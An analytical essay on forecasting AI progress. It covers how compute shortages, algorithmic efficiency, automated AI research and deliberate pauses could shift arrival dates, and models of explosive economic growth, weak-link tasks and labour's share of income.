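Even if we knew exactly what share of progress comes from algorithms, we would not know how fast AI would improve if compute stopped growing. If that share were 42 per cent, progress would continue at 42 per cent of its old pace only if algorithms kept improving as quickly as before. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use most of the chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development compute for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs.

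Some apparent gains from better algorithms also depend on larger training runs. Tadepalli describes a study that retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. The study accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but nearly all of this came from changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. The gains that didn't depend on size were only 2.6-fold over the whole period, or 9 per cent a year. If training runs stopped growing, developers would keep the gains they already had but lose much of this source of further improvement.

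### The case for a delay of several years

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume that algorithmic progress depends entirely on experiment compute. Their model has two parts. A model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, and algorithmic efficiency, A, improves at a rate proportional to

A^(1 − β) × (experiment compute)^λ.

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Because ideas keep getting harder, a steady stream of improvements requires ever more experiments. In the long run, efficiency grows λ ÷ β times as fast as experiment compute. If training and experiment compute grow together, then

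growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of compute,

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1 per cent, and all growth rates are logarithmic.

The paper quotes estimates of about 0.45 for γ and 0.95 for λ ÷ β. If compute grows fourfold a year, these values imply that the horizon doubles about every seven months, as METR found in 2025. If compute only doubles each year, the horizon takes nearly 14 months to double. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon, because algorithmic progress slows too.

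To test part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared different sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Language models within each family differ mainly in compute. Time horizons rose with compute roughly as the model predicts, over about four orders of magnitude, though the gains seemed to level off for the largest language models. This supports the assumed link between compute and time horizons, but the comparison does not test whether better algorithms need more experiments, because the algorithms within a family are the same.

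The researchers then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, in which compute growth starts to slow around 2028. This moved the projected date for a horizon of one work-month at 50 per cent success from 2029 to 2033. At 80 per cent success, the projected date for the same horizon was seven years later than the simple trend implied.

The delay is longer for the harder milestone because more of the work remains when the slowdown starts:

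delay = time remaining at the old pace × (1 ÷ relative pace − 1).

If the rate of progress halves, a milestone six months away slips by six months, and one five years away by five years. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth still cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45 per cent. Allowing for the levelling-off lengthens the delay, from two years to seven for a horizon of one work-week.

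These dates are already outdated. Recent AI models reportedly have a horizon of about a work-week, and the doubling time has fallen to 3.6 months. Under Whitfill and colleagues' model, compute would have had to grow about 15-fold a year to produce that pace, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending on compute has grown only three- to fourfold a year. Cheaper chips explain only a little of the difference. Unless changes to METR's tasks explain the rest, something other than compute must have sped up progress. Whitfill and colleagues allow for this, saying their model holds only until AI can drive software progress without more chips.

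From the newer starting point, a slowdown in 2028 causes much shorter delays. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months until the end of 2027 and every 7.2 months afterwards, it still reaches a work-month in April 2027. It reaches a work-year in October 2028 instead of May 2028, and ten work-years in October 2030 instead of May 2029.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, expects a slowdown largely because of how developers use compute. According to *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series*, a reader's summary and reply, he attributes much of the recent improvement in benchmark scores to models using more compute on each answer (inference compute), which developers pay for every time someone uses the model. Developers can also scale up reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes, but Ord calculates that a tenfold increase in reinforcement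 learning helps only about as much as a threefold increase in inference compute. At that rate, matching a tenfold increase in inference compute would take about 125 times as much reinforcement learning.

Expanding reinforcement learning required little extra compute while it started from a small base. Suppose it uses a tenth as much compute as pretraining, so that the two together use 1.1 units. Expanding reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total to 2 units, but another tenfold expansion raises it to 11. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, from February 2026, Ord still saw room for some of these gains and expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". The rapid progress of 2026 is consistent with that forecast. He also notes that reinforcement learning helps mainly with tasks whose results a computer can check, so progress on other work could slow sooner.

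*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* replies that progress would remain fast even if investment stopped growing as a share of the economy. Algorithms would still improve threefold a year and chips 1.4-fold, so effective compute would rise tenfold every 1.6 years. But the threefold figure comes from years in which the compute used for experiments was growing rapidly. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, if compute grew only 1.4-fold a year, algorithmic progress would slow to about the same rate, and a tenfold rise in effective compute would take 3.5 years, compared with less than 11 months at recent rates.

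METR's own early view was less pessimistic. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced time horizons, METR expected limits on compute to slow the growth of these horizons "somewhat" and extra investment in algorithms to make up part of the loss. It also expected AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, as they now have.

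### Could AI researchers make up for scarce chips?

If AI takes over much of the research, the labour available to improve algorithms could grow far faster than any company can hire. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates this with no growth in compute. It finds that in the year after AI becomes able to automate AI research, progress would probably be more than three times as fast as it is now. Progress could be more than ten times as fast, but not 30 times without a fundamentally new approach. The simulations assume that software now supplies half of all progress, so without more compute, software must improve six times as fast as it does now for overall progress to triple.

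If that is right, a chip shortage would cause little delay if it began after research was automated, but an earlier one could still delay the automation itself. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also points out that training each new generation of models could take months, which would slow the loop even if ideas were plentiful, though it suggests developers could find ways around this.

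AI systems that do research or write code use chips that could otherwise run experiments. Tadepalli explains that when the stock of chips is fixed, giving AI more kinds of research task only spreads the same chips more thinly. The number of AI systems doing research can then grow only if each one needs less compute. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

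Tadepalli estimates that models become about 2.1 times as efficient to run each time cumulative research effort doubles. A self-sustaining loop needs this factor to be at least two, so his central estimate is barely high enough, and his uncertainty range extends far to either side. AI must also become able to do new research tasks quickly enough, and he thinks this condition is more likely to hold than the first. Both held in 49 per cent of his simulations, but he warns against treating this as the probability of a self-sustaining loop. His model also leaves out the compute used for experiments, the input a chip shortage would restrict most directly.

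Cunningham and colleagues offer another test of the loop's present strength. Using rough inputs, they estimate that the loop sustains itself if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) raises research effort by at least 15 per cent. In spring 2026, after Anthropic's models had improved by about 16 points, its staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. That is roughly 9 per cent a point. The 12-fold gain that staff reported in October would be about 10 per cent a point if the best internal model had gained 25 points by then. The true figure is likely to be lower, because staff probably overstate their gains. However, these are averages since early 2025, and the most recent points may have brought larger gains than the earlier ones.

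### How well can research labour replace compute?

The two sides disagree most about what happens when a company has far more research labour but no more compute. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It measures how strongly a company shifts from one input to the other when their relative price changes. In the standard formula,

research output = [w × compute^ρ + (1 − w) × labour^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ.

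The weight w, between 0 and 1, is the importance of compute. Suppose labour rises 100-fold, compute stays at 1, and both inputs have a weight of 0.5. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, and output is

1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 1 + 0.5 ÷ 100) = 1.98.

Even unlimited labour could only double output. At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes the square root of the product of compute and labour, so output rises tenfold and would keep rising with more labour.

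| Elasticity (σ) | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 35 | No limit |

The ceiling also depends on the weight given to compute. At an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling is three if that weight is one third and 1.5 if it is two thirds.

If compute and algorithms each account for half of AI progress and compute stops growing, algorithms would have to improve twice as fast to keep progress on schedule. An elasticity of 0.5 would just about allow this at first. But as ideas became harder to find, a company already at the ceiling could not compensate, and progress would slow.

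Sceptics of the software feedback loop often rely on an elasticity of substitution estimated in other industries. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) discusses one such argument by Epoch AI, which uses an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought note, thinks this understates what AI researchers could do. Studies of factories typically cover cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changes about twofold, while AI could multiply research labour by thousands. These studies also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers could be cleverer and faster as well as more numerous. AI researchers can also test ideas on smaller models, an option with no equivalent in a factory.

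Davidson also argues that research needs compute mainly for experiments, and that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If an improvement halves the compute that a model needs, a lab can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on the same chips. Both inputs to research grow together, so the elasticity hardly matters.

That defence works only if small experiments are informative enough. If researchers have to test their ideas on models close to the size of the largest ones, more efficient algorithms do not help, because developers use the saved computing power to build larger models. Davidson replies that training runs grew faster than the supply of chips over the past decade, so the world could run fewer of these large experiments, yet algorithms did not improve more slowly. This is fairly good evidence against a strict limit but weaker evidence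 against a partial one, because companies were also hiring researchers very quickly, which could have hidden the effect.

He considers an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1 most likely. In that range, scarce compute would barely slow the early stages of acceleration but could slow later stages a great deal. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective compute will grow at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. That growth would equal more than four years of progress at 13.5-fold a year, so a weaker feedback loop could fall well short of it and still offset much of a chip shortage.

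Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour at AI companies. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute had become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so they examined how far the companies had shifted towards it. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would make labour an excellent substitute for compute.

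They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments that a company could run at close to the size of its leading model. Because models had grown, each experiment had become more expensive relative to researchers' pay. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

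Neither estimate deserves much confidence. The companies were building larger models throughout the period, so they may have bought more compute for that reason rather than to replace researchers. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and similar sources.

The estimate near zero has a more serious flaw. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute. As they acknowledge, this gives every company the same number of large experiments in every year. The calculation also uses training compute to help explain research compute, even though they derived one from the other. That alone could push the estimated elasticity towards zero.

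An elasticity of 1 would still not guarantee a self-sustaining loop. If two thirds of the weight is on compute and compute is fixed, doubling AI labour raises research input by only 26 per cent. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill make this adjustment in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, and it cuts the return on research to about a third, well below the level required for the loop to sustain itself. They would prefer to have better data, for example from a company that randomly assigned compute budgets to its research teams. Cunningham and colleagues suggest starting more cheaply by asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

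On present evidence, AI researchers would probably make up for part of a chip shortage but not all of it. The returns to research look too low to sustain a feedback loop on a fixed supply of chips, unless small experiments can replace large ones. But the time-horizon trend has sped up without a matching rise in compute, which is hard to explain if algorithms can improve only as fast as the chip supply grows.

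### Which limits could matter for each arrival date?

The next table assumes that growth in training compute halves on a logarithmic scale at the start of 2028, from 4.5-fold to 2.1-fold a year, and never recovers. The new rate is slightly below the recent growth in the total computing power of AI chips sold, which is 2.5-fold a year and will eventually limit the leading laboratories. The middle column assumes that algorithms keep improving threefold a year, so overall progress falls to 71 per cent of its previous pace. The last column assumes that algorithmic progress slows as much as compute growth does.

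| Arrival without a shortage | Arrival if algorithms keep their pace | Arrival if algorithms slow too |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2027 | Late 2027 | Late 2027 |
| Mid-2028 | September 2028 | Start of 2029 |
| Start of 2032 | August 2033 | Start of 2036 |
| Start of 2042 | September 2047 | Start of 2056 |

A partial feedback loop would bring these dates forward, and a strong one could eliminate the delay. The last row also overstates the risk, because shortages rarely last for decades. If compute growth recovered after four years, the delay would be at most two years, no matter how distant the milestone is.

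If transformative AI arrives in 2027 or 2028, developers will mostly use chips and sites that companies have already ordered or started to build. The main limits are memory, delays in connecting new sites, and how companies divide their existing chips between customers and research. METR found no sign that any of these would significantly slow Anthropic within a year. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) needs only a few per cent of one company's compute to run, so even a fairly severe shortage would probably delay it by months. A war over Taiwan could cause a longer delay. Orbital data centres cannot help in time, because even on SpaceX's optimistic schedule the first satellites will only just have launched.

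If transformative AI would otherwise arrive in the early 2030s, nearly every limit could matter at once. SK hynix expects memory to stay scarce through 2030, and fabs planned today may not reach full production until then. At their 2026 growth rate, the four largest American technology companies would also reach the limits of what they can finance before the decade ends. Turbine orders and state restrictions on data centres add to the risk. A shortage could plausibly delay transformative AI by one to four years.

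Orbital computing could become affordable between 2029 and 2032, but at first it would add only a few gigawatts a year. It also would not relieve a shortage of memory or money.

These limits would still matter if the first SAR arrived early. If it arrived in 2027, companies would be trying to deploy its successors across the economy in the early 2030s, when power and chips could be scarcest.

If transformative AI arrives after 2040, today's queues will matter little. Manufacturers would have had time to build several generations of fabs, and even a nuclear plant that takes 15 years could be running. The remaining limits would be the share of the world's income that people were willing to spend on computing, and perhaps public opposition. Orbital data centres could also provide substantial capacity by then, since SpaceX's licence requires a million satellites by late 2040. But many people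 who expect such late dates think current methods lack some essential idea. If they are right, more compute, whether on the ground or in orbit, would help mainly by allowing more experiments.

### Deliberate pauses

Governments and developers could also slow AI on purpose, which most of these forecasts leave out. A pause can delay AI even when chips are plentiful, and if it also covers the work of AI researchers, it can stop them from making up the lost time. Anthropic's rule of waiting 14 days before it uses a new model for capabilities research is a very mild example. If companies kept buying chips during a longer halt to training, the halt would probably delay AI by less than its own length. With compute growing 2.5-fold a year, a developer would have about 1.6 times as much after a six-month pause as before it. Tadepalli suggests that a government worried about runaway progress should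 target gains in efficiency. In his model, cutting the returns to efficiency research by about 6 per cent would be enough to stop the loop from sustaining itself, but that figure is very uncertain, because his range also includes a required cut of 60 per cent and no cut at all. Such a limit would also be hard to enforce, because efficiency gains are easier to hide than data centres. Cunningham and colleagues think political and social barriers could stop a technically possible acceleration "in its tracks", and they point to at least 20 American data centre projects that local opposition ended in the first three months of 2026.

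## Could AI come to produce a large share of world output?

An AI company could have a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) while the world economy kept growing at about 3 per cent a year. Cotra's definition of transformative AI requires growth to become ten times faster. People who argue about whether growth could speed up that much often mix up four claims.

| Claim | Measure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
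| AI companies earn a large share of world spending | Their revenue compared with world GDP | 0.11% for OpenAI and Anthropic together, at their pace in autumn 2026 |
| AI adds a large share of the value in GDP | Revenue minus inputs from other companies | At most 45% of revenue in Anthropic's case |
| AI does a large share of the world's work | Share of tasks or hours | 5.7% of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025, in Todd's review |
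| AI makes the economy grow faster | Change in the growth rate | No large effect yet |

The share of work done by AI, the share of income earned by AI companies, and the rate of economic growth don't have to rise together. AI might do most office work so cheaply that the companies selling it earn little. Or those companies might earn a tenth of world income while the economy grows no faster than it does today.

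### What AI companies earn now

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, the statement that American companies file before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, 14 times as much as a year earlier. By the end of October, Anthropic's annualised revenue, meaning its latest pace projected over a full year, was $81 billion, according to *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026). Because the company is growing so quickly, that figure is far higher than what customers have actually paid. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz) gives revenue of $35 billion for the 12 months to September.

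OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion in September. The nearly $70 billion that Axios reported that month was apparently a mistake. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* explains that OpenAI had told investors its revenue had grown 70 per cent, and they had applied that growth to an older figure of $40 billion.

The two companies' combined annualised revenue is $131 billion, or 0.11 per cent of a world output of roughly $120 trillion. The companies calculate their figures differently, so the sum is approximate. Adding Google, Microsoft and the Chinese developers would increase the share, though probably not to 1 per cent. The next table shows when the two companies would reach larger shares if world output grew by 5 per cent a year in dollar terms.

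| Growth in revenue | 1% of world output | 10% of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold a year | Spring 2030 | Autumn 2033 |
| Threefold a year | End of 2028 | Early 2031 |
| Tenfold a year | Autumn 2027 | Autumn 2028 |

Anthropic's revenue grew roughly ninefold in 2024 and twelvefold in 2025, but growth has slowed since. Its annualised revenue rose from $65 billion at the end of July to $81 billion at the end of October, or about 2.4-fold a year, and more than half of that increase came in October. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from just over $20 billion at the end of 2025 to $50 billion in September, or about 3.4-fold a year. The threefold row is therefore closest to the present trend.

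Scepticism about such extrapolations has a poor record so far. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* describes a 2025 plan for Anthropic to earn $15.2 billion in 2026 and as much as $70 billion in 2028. The company passed $15.2 billion within six months and reached an annual pace of $71 billion by the end of September 2026.

But 10 per cent of world output would be almost $15 trillion a year in early 2031. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put the pay of all the world's workers at about $50 trillion a year. Allowing for wage growth, customers would have to pay AI companies about a quarter of what workers earn. Software budgets could not cover that, so AI would have to take over a lot of work that companies now hire people to do.

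### Why revenue is a poor measure of AI's contribution

GDP measures total value added, which for Anthropic is its revenue minus what it buys from other companies. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives compute and infrastructure costs of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. Subtracting these from revenue of $16.3 billion leaves about $7.3 billion, or 45 per cent of revenue, and Anthropic's other purchases reduce this further.

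The $8.9 billion still counts towards GDP, but mostly as the value added of Amazon, Google and other companies that supply computing. AI developers' revenue is therefore a reasonable guide to the combined value added of the developers and their supply chain. But adding up revenue at every stage counts some output twice. If a software company pays Anthropic $1 million for its models and sells the finished product for $5 million, GDP rises by at most $5 million, though the two companies' combined revenue is $6 million.

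Revenue can also understate what AI contributes. OpenAI's products reach more than a billion people a week, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates*, and many of them pay nothing. If a billion people each got $10 of free use a month, that would be worth $120 billion a year, nearly as much as the two companies' annualised revenue, and GDP would exclude almost all of it. But free services have distorted growth figures only slightly in the past. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites an estimate that counting free online content would have raised American growth by 0.03 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2014, when growth averaged 2.5 per cent.

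The largest omission is probably the gain to paying customers. A law firm that spends $200 on AI and does an extra $5,000 of work adds nearly $5,000 to GDP, but statisticians record that amount as the output of a law firm. AI could transform the economy in this way while the AI industry remained a small part of it.

### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30 per cent a year. At that rate, the economy would double every two years and eight months. They summarise a 2021 report in which Tom Davidson estimated a 30 per cent chance of such growth this century if developers build sufficiently advanced AI.

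Davidson argues that for thousands of years, a larger population produced more ideas, those ideas improved technology, better technology fed more people, and growth gradually accelerated. This cycle ended around 1900, when richer families began having fewer children. If AI can replace human workers, extra output can pay for more AI workers, and growth can start accelerating again.

Erdil and Besiroglu turn this into a condition. If AI and machines can do every task, growth accelerates when

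b + r > 1.

Here b is the percentage by which output rises when the stock of machines and AI workers grows by 1 per cent, and r is the percentage by which productivity eventually rises when research effort grows by 1 per cent. American data suggest that r is about 0.32, so b has to be more than 0.68 for growth to accelerate. This means that doubling the stock of machines and AI workers has to raise output more than about 1.6-fold. Growth could therefore accelerate even if shortages of land, energy or other inputs that spending cannot quickly increase kept output well short of doubling.

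Their second argument needs no improvement in technology. If AI workers are cheap enough, the economy can grow explosively just by buying more of them. With American figures for labour and capital, the condition is

cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7),

where s is the share of output that the economy invests. In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that matching a human brain, at 10^15 FLOP per second, cost about $15,000 in chips and electricity. An economy investing 20 per cent of its output would just meet the condition. If matching a brain takes 10^16 FLOP per second, the cost rises to $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced.

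Their $15,000 figure leaves out the rest of the data centre. The one-gigawatt site in the earlier example costs $32 billion, plus about $3.5 billion for five years of electricity, or about $85,000 for each of its 417,000 chips. One chip could run two such AI workers with 8-bit numbers, so each worker would cost $42,500. Explosive growth would then require investing 41 per cent of output, compared with the quarter that the world invests now. This weakens the argument but does not defeat it, because the cost could fall. Erdil and Besiroglu cite evidence that computing prices halve every two and a half years. If the whole cost fell that fast, a quarter of output would be enough in less than three years.

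Overall, they thought the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth before 2100 were about even. Their uncertainty about the brain's computing power is large enough by itself to reverse the conclusion of the cost argument.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) also models how investment leads to automation. Investment buys compute, more compute allows AI to do more tasks, automation raises output, and part of the extra output is reinvested in compute. Potlogea and Ho report that output growth in the model can exceed 20 per cent a year once AI has automated 30 per cent of tasks, and passes 30 per cent a year once it has automated 50 to 70 per cent.

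With its standard settings, the model predicts growth of 23 per cent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. They tried to lower the predicted growth by assuming that developers capture only part of the benefit from their research, that investors fear automation will stall, and that workers who lose their tasks never move to others. With all three changes, the simulated economy still grew by 12 per cent a year when AI had automated 40 per cent of tasks.

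The model also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 60 times the total capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta that year. Potlogea and Ho think this is some evidence that the world invests too little, but accept that investors may see something the model leaves out. The second explanation seems more likely. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), arranges every kind of work on one scale of difficulty, so enough compute automates plumbing as well as bookkeeping. Epoch AI acknowledges that in practice AI would probably need robots and other equipment. But the model also leaves out progress in other technologies, which would make growth faster.

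### Could workers' share of income fall to zero?

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo studies the long run instead of the transition. He assumes that AI can do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He divides work into two groups. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or advancing science, must expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, perhaps hospitality or the arts, is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it.

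AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, because any that only people could do would hold back the rest of the economy. From then on, output grows as fast as compute. People may keep doing some supplementary work permanently, because the compute needed to automate it is more valuable in other uses. Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo's suggestion that much of today's work "may never be automated" for this reason.

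Nobody would pay a worker more than the cost of the compute that could do the same job, so labour's share of income has an upper limit:

labour's share ≤ human compute ÷ (human compute + machine compute).

Human compute is the computing power needed to reproduce everyone's work. As machine compute grows, labour's share of income approaches zero and nearly all income goes to the owners of computing. But workers need not become poorer. If output rose from 100 to 1,000 and total wages rose from 50 to 80, people would earn more even though labour's share fell from 50 to 8 per cent.

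Restrepo gives 10^21 FLOP per second as the capacity of all the world's computers. This figure is out of date, because the one-gigawatt site alone has a peak of about 10^21. The 30 gigawatts of AI data centres that existed at the end of 2025 would have 3 × 10^22 if they were equally efficient. At Restrepo's lower estimate of 10^16 for one brain, eight billion people represent 8 × 10^25, about 2,700 times as much. If machine compute grew 2.5-fold a year, it would take almost nine years to match that total, or 14 years at his higher estimate of 10^18 per brain. Until then, the formula alone does not push labour's share below half.

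Restrepo's result holds for many kinds of economy, but only if both of his assumptions are true. It does not show when, if ever, AI could do all work. Limits on power and materials would also limit the growth of compute. Restrepo discloses that he sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, but readers can check his proofs.

### Why a few stubborn tasks can hold back everything else

Economists who expect modest effects can accept that AI will become extremely productive at some tasks, but doubt that this would raise total output much while other tasks still need people.

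Imagine an economy that produces only software and personal care. People spend half their income on each, and they don't want to give up much care just because software becomes cheap. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, total output is

1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ software + 0.5 ÷ care).

AI now automates software, while the output of care stays at 1.

| Software output | Total output | Price of software relative to care | Share of spending on software |
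|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1/4 | 33% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 1/100 | 9% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1/10,000 | 1% |
| Unlimited | 2.00 | Close to zero | Close to zero |

Producing a hundred times as much software less than doubles total output. The price of software falls so far that the automated sector's share of spending drops from half to 1 per cent. If all the programmers retrained as carers and doubled the output of care, total output would rise to 3.9, but software would still account for only 2 per cent of spending.

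The result depends on the elasticity. At an elasticity of 2, people would readily replace care with cheap software. A hundredfold increase in software would raise total output 30-fold, and software would take 91 per cent of spending. Economists who study automation usually assume values below 1 for broad groups of tasks, because a hospital without nurses cannot treat patients, however much paperwork it can process.

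Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call tasks of this kind weak links. They build on work by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who showed in 2019 that such bottlenecks could limit AI's effect on growth. The same model allows explosive growth if AI fully automates both production and research. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives an example from research, where a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

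The best-known low estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise American GDP by less than 2 per cent over ten years. Estimates like his multiply the share of tasks that AI will take over by the average saving on each. Suppose that within ten years AI takes over tasks that make up 5 per cent of all costs and makes them 15 per cent cheaper. The economy's productivity would rise by 0.75 per cent, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year, which is in line with Acemoglu's figure.

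The estimate depends heavily on its inputs. If AI took over tasks that make up 20 per cent of costs and reduced those costs by 35 per cent, the gain would be 7 per cent, or about 0.7 points a year. That happens to match the estimate that Aghion and Simon Bunel reached after questioning some of Acemoglu's choices. Their estimate and Acemoglu's both date from 2024, when no AI model could complete tasks that take a person a week, so Acemoglu's lower figure probably allows for too few tasks.

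Jones and Tonetti study past automation and find that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving workers to quickly improving machines. If American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87 per cent of the productivity growth between then and 2023 would not have happened.

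Jones and Tonetti then simulate two futures. If automation continues as it has across American business, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to automate as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. The paper is preliminary, and its history of automation comes from asking ChatGPT which tasks businesses automated each year, a step they call "heroic".

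### Both sides can use the same formula

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement to how seriously economists take weak links. But Erdil and Besiroglu's case for rapid growth includes them too. In their simplest model, machines produce unlimited amounts at automated tasks, and people move to the remaining share of tasks, f. Output then rises by a factor of

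(1 ÷ f)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ)),

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

| Share of tasks automated | Rise in output, elasticity of one third | Rise in output, elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 50% | 2.8-fold | 4-fold |
| 75% | 8-fold | 16-fold |
| 90% | 32-fold | 100-fold |
| 99% | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold |

Nearly all of the gain comes at the end. If AI takes over three percentage points of all tasks every year for 30 years, at an elasticity of 0.5, economic growth rises from about 6 per cent in the first year to 69 per cent in the thirtieth, because people can concentrate on fewer and fewer bottlenecks. If AI took over half a percentage point a year, growth would start at 1 per cent and still be only 2 per cent a century later.

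The highest of these rates are unrealistic, since no machine produces unlimited amounts. Erdil and Besiroglu note that if AI multiplied the effort on each task by no more than ten, even full automation would raise output at most tenfold. But the pattern explains why two people can agree about weak links and still expect very different growth. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to a talk by Charles Jones, the blogger Bayesian Investor reports that growth in Jones's fastest scenario reaches 13 per cent by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30 per cent by then because he thinks automation will come sooner.

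The recent record of AI in software and mathematics suggests that office work will be automated faster than Jones and Tonetti's historical average implies. It is much weaker evidence about nursing, construction or farming. If people still did a quarter of all tasks, output could rise eightfold at an elasticity of one third. Over 30 years, that would be growth of about 7 per cent a year, well short of Cotra's tenfold acceleration.

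### How much power would an AI workforce need?

Unlimited output would also require unlimited compute. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers. A newer estimate can start from the one-gigawatt site, whose 417,000 chips each perform about 10^15 useful operations per second.

The table is based on one billion white-collar workers, a little over a quarter of the world's workforce, who each work 40 hours a week. AI can work all 168 hours in a week, so one AI worker covers 4.2 jobs. The site costs $6.3 billion a year, plus $0.7 billion for electricity at eight cents per kilowatt-hour.

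| Compute for one AI worker | Basis | Jobs covered by 1 GW | Power for one billion jobs | Yearly cost per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 FLOP per second | A model that uses a trillion parameters for each token and writes 50 tokens a second | 17.5 million | 57 GW | $400 |
| 10^15 | Cotra's estimate for the human brain | 1.75 million | 570 GW | $4,000 |
| 10^16 | Her median for a transformative model with 2020 methods | 175,000 | 5,700 GW | $40,000 |

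Data centres of every kind drew an average of 55 gigawatts in 2025. Meeting the lowest estimate would take about that much power, and meeting the middle one would take ten times as much. The highest would take more than the world's electricity demand in 2030, which is about 3,600 gigawatts based on the IEA's figures.

The first row is closest to how today's AI agents work, but it understates the compute they need. It counts only the tokens that a model writes, while an agent also has to read documents, check its work and repeat failed attempts. Chips also often achieve less than 40 per cent of their maximum speed when running a model for users. If these factors together multiplied the compute per job by ten, the first row would match the second.

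However, if chips keep doing 40 per cent more computation per unit of energy each year, the middle estimate of the power needed falls from 570 to 106 gigawatts in five years, about what the IEA expects all data centres to use in 2030. Better algorithms could reduce it much further, unless developers used the gains to run larger models. A power shortage could therefore stop AI from taking over most office work in 2028, but that is a weak reason to expect a shortage to stop it in 2040.

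The last column shows how AI could do much of the world's work and still earn only a small share of world output. In the middle case, having AI do all the world's white-collar work would cost $4 trillion a year. If competition forced prices down to cost, AI companies and their suppliers would earn about 3 per cent of today's world output for that work, and only 0.3 per cent in the lowest case. Price cuts have already begun. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports that OpenAI reduced prices for its cheaper models, said that use had risen as a result, and told investors that more cuts were possible.

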